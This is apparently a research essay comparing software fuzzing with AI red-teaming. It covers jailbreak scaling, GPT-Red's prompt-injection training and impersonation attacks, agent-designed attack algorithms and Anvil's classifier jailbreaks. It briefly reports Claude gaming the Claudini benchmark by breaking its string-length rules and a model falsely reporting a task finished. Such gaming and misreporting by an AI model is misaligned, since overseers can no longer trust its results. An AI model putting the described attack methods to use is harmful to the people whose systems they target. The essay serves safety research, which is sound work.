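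The pattern varied by program. On the network tool Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did. On libxml2, a library for reading structured documents, coverage grew slowly, jumped, and then grew slowly again. LibFuzzer stops at its first crash, so each run could contribute only one bug. The bug counts are therefore better evidence of how many programs a fuzzer can break than of how many bugs it can find in one program.

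Everything above concerns running more of the same fuzzer. When Böhme and Falk asked security practitioners for comments, Cornelius Aschermann replied that better mutations and feedback can cut the resources needed to find a bug "by orders of magnitude". Böhme and Falk agree that finding more bugs requires smarter fuzzers. But they also recommend comparing fuzzers by the time each takes to find the same bugs, because even a small increase in coverage may be a large improvement. That is a sensible way to measure speed, but it would miss any bug that only one of the fuzzers can find.

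### Different fuzzers on the same programs

EnFuzz, a 2019 system, runs several fuzzers at once and passes useful inputs between them. Its developers tested different mixes of fuzzers on 24 programs from Google's test suite, giving each mix four processor cores for 24 hours and averaging the results of ten repetitions.

| Fuzzers sharing the four cores | Average number of distinct bugs |
|---|---|
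| AFL only | 34 |
| LibFuzzer only | 37 |
| AFL and two close relatives (AFLFast and FairFuzz) | 37 |
| The same three and LibFuzzer | 53 |
| AFL, AFLFast, LibFuzzer and Radamsa | 60 |

Combining AFL with its close relatives added only three bugs. Adding LibFuzzer, which measures coverage differently, and Radamsa, which generates inputs differently, produced the big gains. Computing power was equal throughout, so the extra bugs came from the variety of methods.

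Sharing inputs also mattered. The mix of AFL and its relatives found 37 bugs with sharing and 12 without it. In the image library libpng, which OSS-Fuzz had already tested continuously, EnFuzz found a vulnerability that five fuzzers missed when each ran alone for 24 hours on four cores. Reaching it took six function calls and eleven comparisons, and EnFuzz's developers credit the shared inputs. A combination can therefore find bugs that none of its members finds alone in the same time, although the members might have found them in a longer run.

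Later systems choose among fuzzers while a test runs. *autofz* (2023) found more bugs on average than individual fuzzers or EnFuzz. It also reports which bugs only one fuzzer found and which bugs each fuzzer missed, which is more useful for judging reach than a total. Legion, the system in *Ensemble Fuzzing with Dynamic Resource Scheduling and Multidimensional Seed Evaluation* (2025), keeps a shared pool of inputs and redistributes them to its fuzzers in each round.

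These systems are useful mainly because no single fuzzer is best at everything. *UNIFUZZ* (2020) tested fuzzers on a range of programs, with 30 repetitions, and found none that beat the others on every program.

But fuzzers can overlap heavily when they have more time. Hassler, Görz and Lipp (2025), in *A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools*, ran 13 fuzzers on seven programs containing 112 known bugs. Each fuzzer had ten 48-hour runs, and a bug counted if the fuzzer found it at least once. Together the fuzzers found 43 bugs, but the best one, AFL++, found 37, so the other twelve added only six. All 13 fuzzers found the same quarter of the 43.

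This result conflicts with the EnFuzz result less than it seems to. Hassler and colleagues ran their fuzzers separately, so no fuzzer could build on another's progress. Many of the 13 fuzzers were also related to AFL. Ten two-day runs also give a slow fuzzer many chances to catch up, so some bugs that only one fuzzer has found after a day may take the others longer to find.

The same study compared fuzzers with five static analysers, tools that inspect source code without running it. Two researchers read the analysers' reports and confirmed that they had detected only 12 of the 112 bugs. An automatic count had put the number at 40, only ten of which the fuzzers also found, but it credited an analyser for reporting a similar type of error in the right function, even if the report described something else. The analysers may still find bugs that fuzzers miss, but far fewer than the 30 implied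 by the automatic count.

Hassler and colleagues also found why the fuzzers failed. In PHP, OpenSSL and libxml2, the fuzzers never ran the code containing many of the bugs they missed. In SQLite, libpng and the document library Poppler, they often ran the faulty code without meeting the conditions for a failure. One PHP bug occurs only on 32-bit computers, and because the researchers had built every program for 64-bit ones, no fuzzer could have triggered it, however long it ran.

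Adding AI to a fuzzer does not always help. *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing* (2023) tested fuzzers that use a neural network to guide their changes to inputs, and reported that all of them found fewer crashing inputs than the ordinary fuzzers they were built on. A newer system, *FunFuzz* (2026), had better results. It uses a language model to test the compiler GCC, and it kept finding new types of crash throughout a 24-hour test, while an earlier fuzzer, Fuzz4All, levelled off sooner. FunFuzz identifies crash types automatically, though, so some may share a cause.

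### An AI agent and a new bug in SQLite

Since 2024, AI models have found serious bugs by reading code, forming a theory about what might be wrong and testing it. An early example is Big Sleep, an agent built by Google's Project Zero and DeepMind. Google Project Zero (2024) reported that Big Sleep had found an exploitable memory error in SQLite, a database engine. The team believed it was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown bug of this type in widely used software.

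The researchers gave the agent recent changes to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related problems that the developers had not fixed. In the successful run, the agent used Gemini 1.5 Pro to read the relevant code, write test inputs and run them in a debugger. One of its tests crashed the program, though the cause was slightly different from the problem it had set out to find.

SQLite had been fuzzed for years, but most of that fuzzing took place before this bug existed. Google found the bug before it reached an official release. The fuzzing set-ups in use at the time could not have caught it either, because OSS-Fuzz tested a version of SQLite built without the extension that contained the faulty function, and another harness used an older copy of the function that did not have the bug.

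The researchers then gave AFL a fairer test by running it on the same program the agent had examined and checking that the starting inputs contained the relevant keywords. AFL found nothing in 150 hours of processor time. The team concluded that AFL would find the bug quickly only if it started with an input very close to the one that caused the crash, because code coverage was a poor guide.

So the standard set-ups could not have found the bug, and AFL was very unlikely to. But 150 hours is only about six days on one processor core, and AFL is badly suited to database queries, since most random changes make a query invalid. The Big Sleep team thought that a fuzzer designed for the specific target would probably find vulnerabilities at least as effectively as its agent.

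### Old bugs and Claude Mythos Preview

A bug in the video library FFmpeg is better evidence that AI can find what fuzzers miss. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic's model found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, which is among the most thoroughly fuzzed programs in the world. The mistake dates from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 made it a vulnerability. They say every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed it, and they attribute the model's success to a "qualitative difference" in what advanced language models can do.

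The bug appears only if a single video frame contains 65,536 slices, while real videos use a handful. FFmpeg counts the slices with a large integer but copies each slice's number into a table whose entries hold a much smaller range. At 65,536 slices, the last slice gets the number that the table uses to mean "empty", and FFmpeg writes to memory it should not.

PiunikaWeb (2026) repeats Anthropic's statement that automated tools had run the faulty line five million times. That is fewer than it sounds, since AFL tried 63.6 million inputs in 12 hours in Böhme's experiment. If every run of the line had the same independent chance of triggering the bug, five million runs without triggering it would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a chance above about 1 in 1.7 million per run.

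How fuzzers search better explains the misses. A frame with 1,000 slices runs much the same code as one with ten, so coverage does little to guide a fuzzer towards 65,536. A reader of the code can notice that the counter and the table have different limits and work out which input would expose the mismatch.

Whether a fuzzer could have found the bug depends on how engineers set it up. A fuzzer can never find it if its size limit leaves no room for 65,536 slices, and even with enough room, an ordinary fuzzer probably has only a tiny chance. A fuzzer built to produce frames with huge numbers of slices might find it quickly, but an engineer would first have to think of trying that.

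Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The bug lets an attacker crash a computer over the network, but only if one number passes two contradictory checks, that it is below one limit and that it is above a higher one. A number can pass both because a calculation in the code gives the wrong answer when two numbers are very far apart. Anthropic found this bug and several dozen others in about 1,000 runs, which cost less than $20,000 in total. Carlini and colleagues do not describe any earlier fuzzing of this part of OpenBSD, so the case is stronger evidence that human review misses such bugs than that fuzzing does.

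Fuzzers could also find some of the model's other bugs. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-8E67XSC7 · ffmpeg/ffmpeg* describes a memory error in one of FFmpeg's audio decoders that three separate fuzzing runs reproduced. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-NGTJ413W · ffmpeg/ffmpeg* describes an error in another decoder, triggered by an audio stream that a fuzzer had generated. Anthropic credits Mythos Preview with both discoveries. These cases suggest that the model sometimes finds bugs by running ordinary tools on neglected code, which a person could also have done.

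Anthropic also compared Mythos Preview with two earlier models on about 1,000 projects from OSS-Fuzz. Each model ran once on each of roughly 7,000 places where outside data enters the code, and the researchers graded the worst crash from 1 to 5. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each produced about 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels and one at level 3. Mythos Preview produced 595 at the two lowest levels and a handful at levels 3 and 4. At ten places it reached level 5, which means full control over what the program does next.

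The stronger model clearly found more severe failures with the same number of runs. But these may not be new kinds of failures, because the totals do not show how many of its crashes had the same causes as those the weaker models found. The weaker models also had only one run at each place. With ten or a hundred, they might have found as many of the minor crashes, and perhaps some of the severe ones.

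Even a strong model tends to repeat itself. Carlini and colleagues told each copy of Mythos Preview to concentrate on a different file, partly to keep the copies from finding the same bug hundreds of times. Some of the variety in the results therefore came from how the researchers divided the work.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind most websites, fixed two critical flaws that could let attackers take over web servers. In *PHP2Shell*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI said frontier AI had found the problem before attackers did.

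*PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call* (Tredger, 2026) quotes the BBC's Joe Tidy, who said that researchers had suspected a flaw in 2024 but could not work out how to exploit it. Other researchers later used OpenAI's models to develop a working attack. On this account, people had already noticed the possible weakness, and researchers used AI to show that it was dangerous.

That is still a gain, because developers may leave a theoretical flaw alone until someone proves that it matters. AI models have also quickly become better at turning flaws into attacks. When Carlini and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 to turn known Firefox bugs into working attacks, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same experiment. But turning a suspected flaw into an attack is a different task from finding it, so the PHP case is weak evidence about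 which bugs fuzzers can reach.

PHP had already undergone other tests. The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) describes a two-month professional audit in 2024 that included code review and tests of the running software. The audit covered only the most critical parts of the code because money was limited.

Researchers had also built a fuzzer called FlowFusion to find memory errors in PHP. NUS Computing's *Fusing the Flows* explains that PHP's existing tests each check one feature, so they rarely expose bugs that arise when features interact. FlowFusion combines these tests, and it found flaws that had been in PHP for decades. An attacker can therefore find long-overlooked bugs by searching in a new way, even without a language model.

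None of this shows why fuzzers missed the two flaws of October 2026. A fuzzer may never have run the relevant code, or may have run it without the conditions needed to trigger the flaw. In either case, it would have failed to generate the right input. It may also have triggered the flaw without a visible crash, which would be a failure of detection that more attempts would not fix.

### What carries over to language models

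Using more of the same attacker probably has diminishing returns in red-teaming, as it does in fuzzing, because some language model failures are likely to be much easier to find than others. The fuzzing evidence is also a reason for red-teamers to combine attackers that work in different ways and to let one build on another's partial successes. The size of the gain is uncertain, because the numbers from software do not apply to language models.

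A red-teaming test of a chatbot without its web browser can't expose a failure that depends on web pages, just as OSS-Fuzz could not find the SQLite bug in an extension it left out.

Other advantages of software testing are harder for red-teamers to reproduce. A sanitizer can confirm a memory error almost beyond doubt, whereas red-teamers usually depend on a fallible judge. Anthropic reported 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox, and all were real. Results can be much worse without a reliable check. Of the 424 static-analyser reports that Hassler and colleagues read, only 35 identified one of the known bugs.

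A program also stays the same during a test and usually responds to the same input in the same way. A language model's replies vary, so an input that sometimes works can fail on a given attempt. Companies update their models and filters, which can change the target between tests.

Language models have no close equivalent of code coverage either. An ordinary program runs different code for different inputs, but a typical language model does nearly the same sequence of calculations for every input. An adaptive attacker usually has to rely on the judge's scores, which may not show whether it is exploring a new weakness or returning to an old one.

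Finally, engineers can trace a software bug to particular lines of code. They could date the FFmpeg mistake to 2003 and check that OSS-Fuzz had left the faulty part of SQLite out of its tests. A failure in a language model rarely has such a definite location, so if an attacker finds nothing, red-teamers usually can't check whether it came close to a weakness.

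## Experiments that vary the attacker and hold the target fixed

Red-teamers can rarely trace a language model's failure to a definite cause, but they can run different attackers against the same target and compare the results. If the goals, the budget and the judge also stay the same, any difference beyond chance should come from the attackers. Most of these experiments record only how often each attacker succeeds. A few also report which tasks each attacker succeeded on and how, which is more useful for telling whether stronger attackers find new kinds of failures or the same ones faster.

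### More capable attackers succeed more often

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested how attack success depends on the capability gap between attacker and target. The first version, titled *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, covered more than 500 attacker-target pairs. A 2026 revision covers more than 600, from 22 attackers and 29 targets. The attackers imitated human red-teamers, and an attack counted as successful if any of up to 25 attempts at a request worked.

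More capable models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. For each target, the researchers fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that can take the form

success = 1 / (1 + e^−(m + kg)).

Here g is the capability gap, positive when the attacker is more capable. The number m sets the success rate when attacker and target are equally capable, and k sets how steeply success rises with the gap. The curve is nearly flat at both ends, because an attacker far ahead of its target almost always succeeds and one far behind almost always fails. A modest improvement barely changes the success rate of either.

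On average, the capability gap accounts for about 60% of the variation in success against a given target (R² ≈ 0.6). The revised title replaces "laws" with "trends", which better suits a moderate fit. Part of the remaining variation comes from the attack method, since more effective methods shifted the curve and made it steeper.

Scores on the social science sections of MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, were the best predictor of a good attacker. Panfilov and colleagues recommend that developers measure how persuasive and manipulative their models are. But models that do well in social science also tend to do well in other subjects, so the correlation is weak evidence that persuasion is the skill that matters. The trend also describes general-purpose models that follow attack instructions, so a smaller model trained to attack, like the one Padmakumar and colleagues built,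 may do much better than its benchmark scores suggest.

The experiment measures how often attacks succeed, not how varied the successful attacks are. If each attempt on a request has a 5% chance of working, 25 attempts will break about 72% of requests. If the chance is 10%, they will break about 93%. An attacker could improve that much by using the same strategy more skilfully against the same weakness.

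An attacker's failures are just as hard to interpret, because an attacker with an 11% chance of success per attempt will fail 25 times in a row about 5% of the time.

### Speed and ceiling in budget curves

To find out whether a weak attacker has reached its limit or only needs more attempts, researchers can watch success grow as it spends more. Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, did this for four types of attack. One optimises the attack mathematically, one has a language model refine its own prompts, one samples many attempts and selects among them, and one uses a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates promising attacks. The researchers measured every budget in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations performed, and fitted a saturating exponential:

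success = a(1 − e^(−b × compute)).

Success approaches the ceiling a as compute grows, at a speed set by b. An attack reaches half its ceiling after about 0.69/b units of compute and 95% after about 3/b.

Suppose an attacker has a ceiling of 40% and a speed of 1. The table compares it with an attacker that is twice as fast and with one whose ceiling is twice as high.

| Units of compute | Original attacker | Twice the speed | Twice the ceiling |
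|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.8% | 7.3% | 7.6% |
| 1 | 25% | 35% | 51% |
| 5 | 39.7% | 40.0% | 79% |

At small budgets, success is roughly speed × ceiling × compute, so doubling the speed has almost the same effect as doubling the ceiling. The results differ more as the original attacker gets closer to its ceiling. A short test can therefore show that one attacker is stronger without showing whether it is faster or has a higher ceiling.

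Wang and colleagues found that prompting-based attacks tended to use compute most efficiently, and that they were both highly successful and hard to detect. When prompting and optimisation started from the same state, prompting improved the attack more effectively. This suggests that prompting improves attacks faster, and perhaps that it can improve them further. But the study compared methods, and using a more capable model with one of those methods might have a different effect.

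A fitted ceiling may also be an artefact of averaging. Wang and colleagues found that misinformation was typically easier to elicit than other kinds of harm. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) found that the compute needed to break one model varied up to about fivefold across categories of harm. If an attacker breaks the easy goals quickly and the hard ones slowly, its average success can seem to level off while the attacker is still making progress on the hard goals.

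Other models of repeated attempts put no ceiling below 100% on the share of requests that are eventually broken. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* uses a power law: the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts shrinks in proportion to N^(−α). A larger α means risk grows faster with more attempts.

*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) shows how this kind of slow growth can arise and how a stronger attack can end it. If a single reply to a given request is safe with probability P, then all k replies are safe with probability P^k. The expected share of requests with no unsafe reply after k samples is therefore the average of P^k over all requests.

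For example, suppose P is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average of P^k is then 1/(k + 1), so 10% of requests remain unbroken after 9 samples and 1% after 99. Each further tenfold reduction takes about ten times as many samples, because the remaining requests are those the target almost always refuses. Suppose a stronger attack spreads P evenly between 0 and 0.9, so no request has more than a 90% chance of a safe reply. The average becomes 0.9^k/(k + 1), and only about 3 requests in 10 million remain unbroken after 99 samples.

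Halder and colleagues saw both patterns in real models. When they attacked the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with optimised text, failures became rarer at the faster, exponential rate. Against a stronger GPT model, growth stayed close to the slower pattern even under attack.

In their model, an attacker who keeps trying eventually breaks every request, so the stronger attack is formally only faster. In practice, the difference in speed can be too large to make up with more attempts. In the example above, the weaker attack would need more than three million samples to match what the stronger one does with 99, so a developer with a realistic budget could break some requests only with the stronger attack.

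However, neither type of curve counts weaknesses, so a higher ceiling may come from one weakness that affects more requests.

The resources an attack needs also depend on what the researchers count. According to *Risk Under Pressure*, gradient attacks, which use the target's internal calculations, need much more computation on larger targets, but size gives little protection against low-effort templates. Attackers can avoid some of that computation by developing an attack on a smaller model and transferring it to the larger one, so an attack can need fewer resources without being any more inventive.

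*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* found that, on classification tasks, attack success rose smoothly with attack compute even against models trained to resist attacks. Hardening a target may therefore not soon end the gains from using more compute.

### GPT-Red and the harder tasks

OpenAI's GPT-Red allows a closer comparison because its developers tested it alongside the model it started from. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker trained mainly for prompt injection. In the most worrying form of this attack, an AI agent reads a web page, email or file containing hostile instructions and follows them as if they were legitimate.

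In each round of training, GPT-Red receives a goal, such as stealing simulated private data, and one place where it may insert material. This could be a search result or a file that the target will read. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the target and revises it based on the response. It can also write code to generate and combine attacks. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by changing files that a real attacker could not reach.

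GPT-Red earns a reward if its final attack works. The targets train at the same time and earn rewards for resisting attacks and completing their original tasks. OpenAI used about as much computing power on this training as on the reinforcement learning of its recent production models.

GPT-Red's training started from GPT-5.5's weights, so comparing the two shows what that training adds. On scenarios from a public prompt-injection contest, GPT-Red outperformed human red-teamers. It also succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 when both made the same number of trial attacks. GPT-Red tended to make more trial attacks when it could, so some, but not all, of its overall advantage over GPT-5.5 came from making more of them.

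The most revealing test used ten data-theft tasks that GPT-Red had not trained on. The target was a coding agent running on GPT-5.4 mini. The two attackers, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5, had the same tools, and each made three independent runs. Each could choose which task to attack next and apply what it learned on one task to others. The researchers compared the number of successful injections with the number of tokens (pieces of text) each attacker had used.

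GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red on the easy tasks but then stopped making progress, while GPT-Red went on to break harder ones. GPT-Red's advantage looks more like an ability to break harder tasks than greater speed. If it had been faster at everything, it should have pulled ahead on the easy tasks too.

But GPT-5.5 may have been able to do the hard tasks, only much more slowly. Giving it ten or a hundred times as many tokens would test this. Ten tasks and three runs are also a small sample. GPT-5.5 may also have been reluctant to attack, because it is a production model trained to refuse some harmful requests. Training may have made GPT-Red more willing to attack as well as more skilful.

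Harder tasks do not necessarily involve new kinds of failure. All ten tasks had the same type of goal and the same target. A task may be hard because the agent is working on something else when it reads the hostile text, or because the data to be stolen takes more steps to reach. A better attacker could overcome these obstacles and still exploit the same weakness as in the easy tasks, in which case one repair would stop the attacks on both easy and hard tasks.

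On the other hand, GPT-5.5 could reuse whatever had worked on the easy tasks, and it still stalled on the hard ones. This is some evidence that the hard tasks required something different, though GPT-5.5 may just have lacked the skill.

OpenAI could train the target to resist the attacks that succeeded on the easy tasks, then check whether GPT-Red's attacks on the hard tasks still worked. It could also give GPT-5.5 a short description of the strategy GPT-Red used. If GPT-5.5 then succeeded, it had lacked the idea. If it still failed, it had probably lacked the skill to carry out the strategy.

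The best candidate for a new kind of failure in the paper is an attack in which GPT-Red learned to write text that the target mistook for its own reasoning. Simple prompt injections instead tell the target to ignore its earlier instructions. A model that has learned to distrust orders from outsiders might still be vulnerable to imitated reasoning, so the two attacks plausibly exploit different weaknesses. Imitating the target's reasoning was new compared with earlier attacks, but other researchers found the same strategy at about the same time, so finding it did not require GPT-Red.

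An early version of GPT-Red also attacked nine models, and attacks that worked on one did not always work on the others. Some attacks probably exploited weaknesses particular to one model, though they might have needed only small adjustments to work on the others.

A strong attacker can also succeed with an old strategy, such as impersonation. OpenAI set GPT-Red against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red posed as a trusted administrator and got the agent to cut a price, order an expensive item for resale at 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red had worked out how to make the impersonation convincing to this agent.

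Better search can also make an attacker that is only faster look as if it can find failures that others can't, as in the "bad!" example. In one exercise, GPT-Red found a secret four-digit number by repeatedly narrowing the range of possibilities. With yes-or-no answers, this takes at most 14 questions, while guessing each number in turn takes about 5,000 attempts on average.

Some attacks that are counted as successes don't expose a real failure in the target. In one of the paper's examples, the target's instructions ban symbols and pictograms, an attacker asks for a reply in Chinese, and the automatic judge counts the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say that their attackers commonly exploit ambiguities like this, so a category of attack that looks new may only reveal a badly written rule.

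### Four hundred attacks on the same server

Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, separated reliability from variety by having four older language models each attempt the same attack 100 times. The target was a server with three deliberate vulnerabilities: a flaw in a web shop's database search, a weak password for remote login, and a file server that let anyone read confidential files. Each run could last up to 25 steps, and full success meant exploiting all three services.

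| Model (100 runs each) | Runs with full success | Distinct strategies | Runs that reused a stolen password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 48 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 28 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 98 | 49 |
| qwen2.5-coder:14b | 25 | 69 | 57 |

Gemini was the most reliable but never tried a password from the file server on the remote login service. GPT-4o-mini tried this in almost half its runs and took a different path nearly every time, but it fully succeeded much less often than Gemini. Qwen was the least reliable and reused passwords most. It often reported the job finished after breaking into only one or two services.

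A developer who picked Gemini, the attacker with the highest success rate, would never have seen it use a stolen password to move from one service to another. More runs would probably not have helped much, because Gemini never reused a password in 100 runs, which puts its chance of doing so in this set-up probably below about 3% per run. GPT-4o-mini's rate was at least 16 times higher. Time to first break-in would not have revealed this difference either, because all four models usually broke in within 15 to 30 seconds.

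Most of the 98 strategies are different routes to the same three vulnerabilities, which Erdem had planted in advance, so they don't represent 98 kinds of failure. Password reuse is a more meaningful difference because it shows how a leak in one service can give an attacker access to another, and a company could still be exposed to it after fixing the web shop.

Differences in the set-up may explain some of the results. Qwen could see its entire conversation, so it could easily recall a password from many steps earlier. According to Erdem's description of the method, the other three saw only about their last five exchanges. But elsewhere the paper groups GPT-4o-mini with the configurations that kept the most history, and also suggests that GPT-4o-mini's longer runs gave it more chances to reuse a password.

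The order of the attacks may matter even more. The instructions listed the remote login service before the file server. A model that followed this order would have attacked the login service before finding the stored password, and would have had little reason to go back and try the password there. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen instead attacked the file server first in 82% and 63% of runs. The difference in password reuse could therefore come from which service each model attacked first, and a developer could change that with a different prompt.

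Claude's figures are the hardest to compare. Its 61% success rate understates its reliability, because overloaded Anthropic servers interrupted all 39 runs that did not fully succeed. The interruptions may also have affected its count of strategies. In addition, Claude ran at a higher temperature, which makes a model's choices more random.

Even the comparison between Gemini and GPT-4o-mini, which ran at the same temperature, covers only one server. It shows that one attacker can be more reliable and less varied than another, but not how often that happens.

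### AI agents that design attack algorithms

An AI can also do the researcher's job of designing the attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents wrote algorithms that search for a short string of text to add to a prompt, meant to make the target produce a particular reply. These algorithms need open-box access to the target.

The agents, most often Claude Opus 4.6, started with a library of 33 earlier methods and their results. They then worked in a loop:

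1. The agent reads the existing methods and results.
2. It proposes a new method and writes the code.
3. It tests the method with a fixed amount of computing power.
4. It studies the result and begins again.

Each method's score was its loss, which falls as the target becomes more likely to produce the desired reply. Fixed computing budgets kept the final methods comparable, but these budgets did not include the computing used to run the agent that designed the methods.

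The researchers first had Claude attack GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that screens messages for danger. Claude developed its methods using one harmful request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others. Claude's best method succeeded on 80%, compared with 47.5% for the best earlier method. Some earlier methods had achieved a lower loss on the original request, so Claude's advantage was that its methods worked better on new requests.

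In a second experiment, the agents developed methods by trying to make small, unrelated models produce random text. The best methods then succeeded in all 50 prompt-injection tests against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist such attacks. The best earlier method succeeded in 82%, even after automatic tuning.

Most of this progress came from Claude repeatedly merging ideas from published methods, then trying many settings for the most promising combinations. New ideas were rare and were mostly ways to get a search unstuck, such as randomly changing part of the text. The researchers write that they "did not observe fundamental algorithmic novelty".

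But recombination reduced the loss much more than tuning alone. The researchers ran an automatic tuning program for 100 trials on each of 25 earlier methods, or 2,500 trials in total. In fewer than 100 experiments, Claude's best method reached about a tenth of the loss of the best tuned method. An attacker can therefore gain a lot by combining familiar components in a way nobody has tried.

The agents relied heavily on the earlier work in the library. When they started with only one well-known method instead of the full library, Claude's best loss rose from 0.12 to 2.12, and GPT-5.5's rose from 1.06 to 6.03. Both agents still had internet access. Claude used it to find another published method and download a small model that the method needed, while GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting the settings of the method it had.

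Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, matched Claude on the random-text task, and GPT-5.5 did worse than both, which is not the order that general ability might suggest. Too few agents took part to establish a trend, and the task differs from the conversations that Panfilov and colleagues studied. Still, the results suggest that the best base model for writing persuasive attacks may not be the best for designing algorithms.

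The evidence is mixed on whether the agents explored different ideas. Two separate runs of Claude against the OpenAI safety model produced very different algorithms, with success rates of 75% and 80%. On the random-text task, however, Claude and Kimi, which come from different companies, independently arrived at the same central idea.

Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 found a method the others missed, which was to put the desired text into the prompt and have the target repeat it. This method scored very well on the random-text task but did worse than the tuned earlier methods at real prompt injection. The researchers excluded it from the main comparison. In another run, Claude ran out of legitimate methods and began to game the test, for instance by using longer strings than the rules allowed. Its reported loss fell, but the changes did not help on new requests.

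The paper's success rates measure the power of one general type of attack. All the leading methods search for text that pushes the target towards a chosen reply, so they may exploit the same weakness even though their code differs. The researchers say the results are not a step change in jailbreak strength. They also suspect that their set-up limited the agents' originality, because the agents had to test complete attacks and could not easily explore half-formed ideas as a human researcher would.

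The gains from recombination also make older comparisons less reliable, because a new attack may beat an old one only because nobody tuned the old one properly. The researchers recommend comparing new attacks with earlier methods after AI agents have tried to improve them. This would make it harder to mistake better engineering for a new idea, but someone would still need to examine the failures to see whether any were new.

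## Contests between human and automated red-teamers

Developers also have people test their models, through contractors, contests and bug bounties, which pay anyone who reports a serious flaw. A person and a language model probably differ more in how they search for failures than two language models do, so a contest between them is a good way to see what each one misses.

### From single messages to conversations

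In 2024, human red-teamers clearly outperformed automated ones. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), human red-teamers attacked defended models in conversations of several messages. They succeeded on more than 70% of the requests in a standard test set, while automated attacks against the same defences succeeded on less than 10%.

But those automated attacks sent only one message each, so some of the human advantage may have come from the format. Newer automated attackers can hold a conversation and adapt to the target's replies.

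Wallace and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 with human red-teamers on scenarios from the 2025 Indirect Prompt Injection challenge. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and did better when it could first try attacks on the target, which shows how much feedback matters. GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than the humans or GPT-5.5, although the challenge's goals and settings differed from those in its training.

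In a separate experiment, one attacker model succeeded more often when it could learn from each reply than when it used the same number of queries on independent attempts. The difference grew with the number of queries.

The contest results are counts of scenarios, so they don't show whether GPT-Red exploited weaknesses that the human attackers had missed. GPT-Red may also have had better information, because in training it often had access to the probabilities that the target assigned to each piece of text. A human contestant would not normally see these.

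People may still find kinds of failure that GPT-Red does not search for. GPT-Red is allowed to insert material in only one place, so a real attacker who controls several sources at once could use attacks that it has never tried.

### Anthropic's contest with its bug bounty

Anthropic has run the most detailed contest so far. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal from February 2026 to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty combined. The targets were classifiers, separate models that screen conversations for help with chemical or biological weapons.

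These classifiers had become hard for people to beat. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by Anthropic researchers, describes a version that went through more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming. No attack got it to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. In a later bounty, participants spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a highly severe jailbreak for only one of eight questions and weaker ones for three others, according to *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), an account of Anthropic's results by the Chinese technology news outlet 智东西.

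Anthropic's automated system, Anvil, starts many independent Claude sessions, which attack the target and its classifier in parallel and revise their messages based on the responses. Researchers can suggest starting strategies, such as spreading a request over several messages or asking in another language. They also have to turn off the attacking model's safeguards, which blocked up to 97% of sessions in one test when left on.

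For the biology contest, Anthropic compared Anvil with bounties that ran from April to September 2026. The comparison used the same eight questions and three generations of classifiers, which made 24 pairings. Anvil found a more severe jailbreak than the best human submission in 23 pairings and tied in the other. Anvil took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

The time difference partly reflects how many sessions Anvil can run at once. But 智东西 reports that Anvil's jailbreaks were also more severe on average after the same number of requests, so it used each request more effectively. Its three best universal jailbreaks, which work on several questions with small changes, were more severe than the two best human ones, both on average and in the worst case.

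The 23 wins are not independent of each other, because the questions all concern one subject, the classifiers are successive versions of one safeguard, and one universal jailbreak could account for several wins. Anthropic also built the system, set the goal and judged whether the system had met it. Still, a result this lopsided would be hard to explain by luck or small scoring errors.

Anthropic tested whether its internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those from the bounty. Anvil could pass this test by finding more severe versions of jailbreaks that people already knew, even if it missed some of what they had found.

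### Fifty-four attack strategies

Anthropic also compared how the two sides attacked. According to 智东西, researchers sampled the human and Anvil attack records. Claude then described the approach in each attack and grouped similar approaches into 54 strategies.

| Who used the strategy | Number of strategies | How they scored |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 30 | Anvil had the higher average on 21 |
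| Humans only | 18 | Median of 0.38 |
| Anvil only | 6 | Median of 0.65 |

People used 48 of the 54 strategies and Anvil used 36. Thirty of Anvil's strategies also appeared in the human sample, so most of its advantage in severity probably came from carrying out familiar strategies better. If both sides were equally good at those 30 strategies, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 9 would occur by chance only about 4% of the time.

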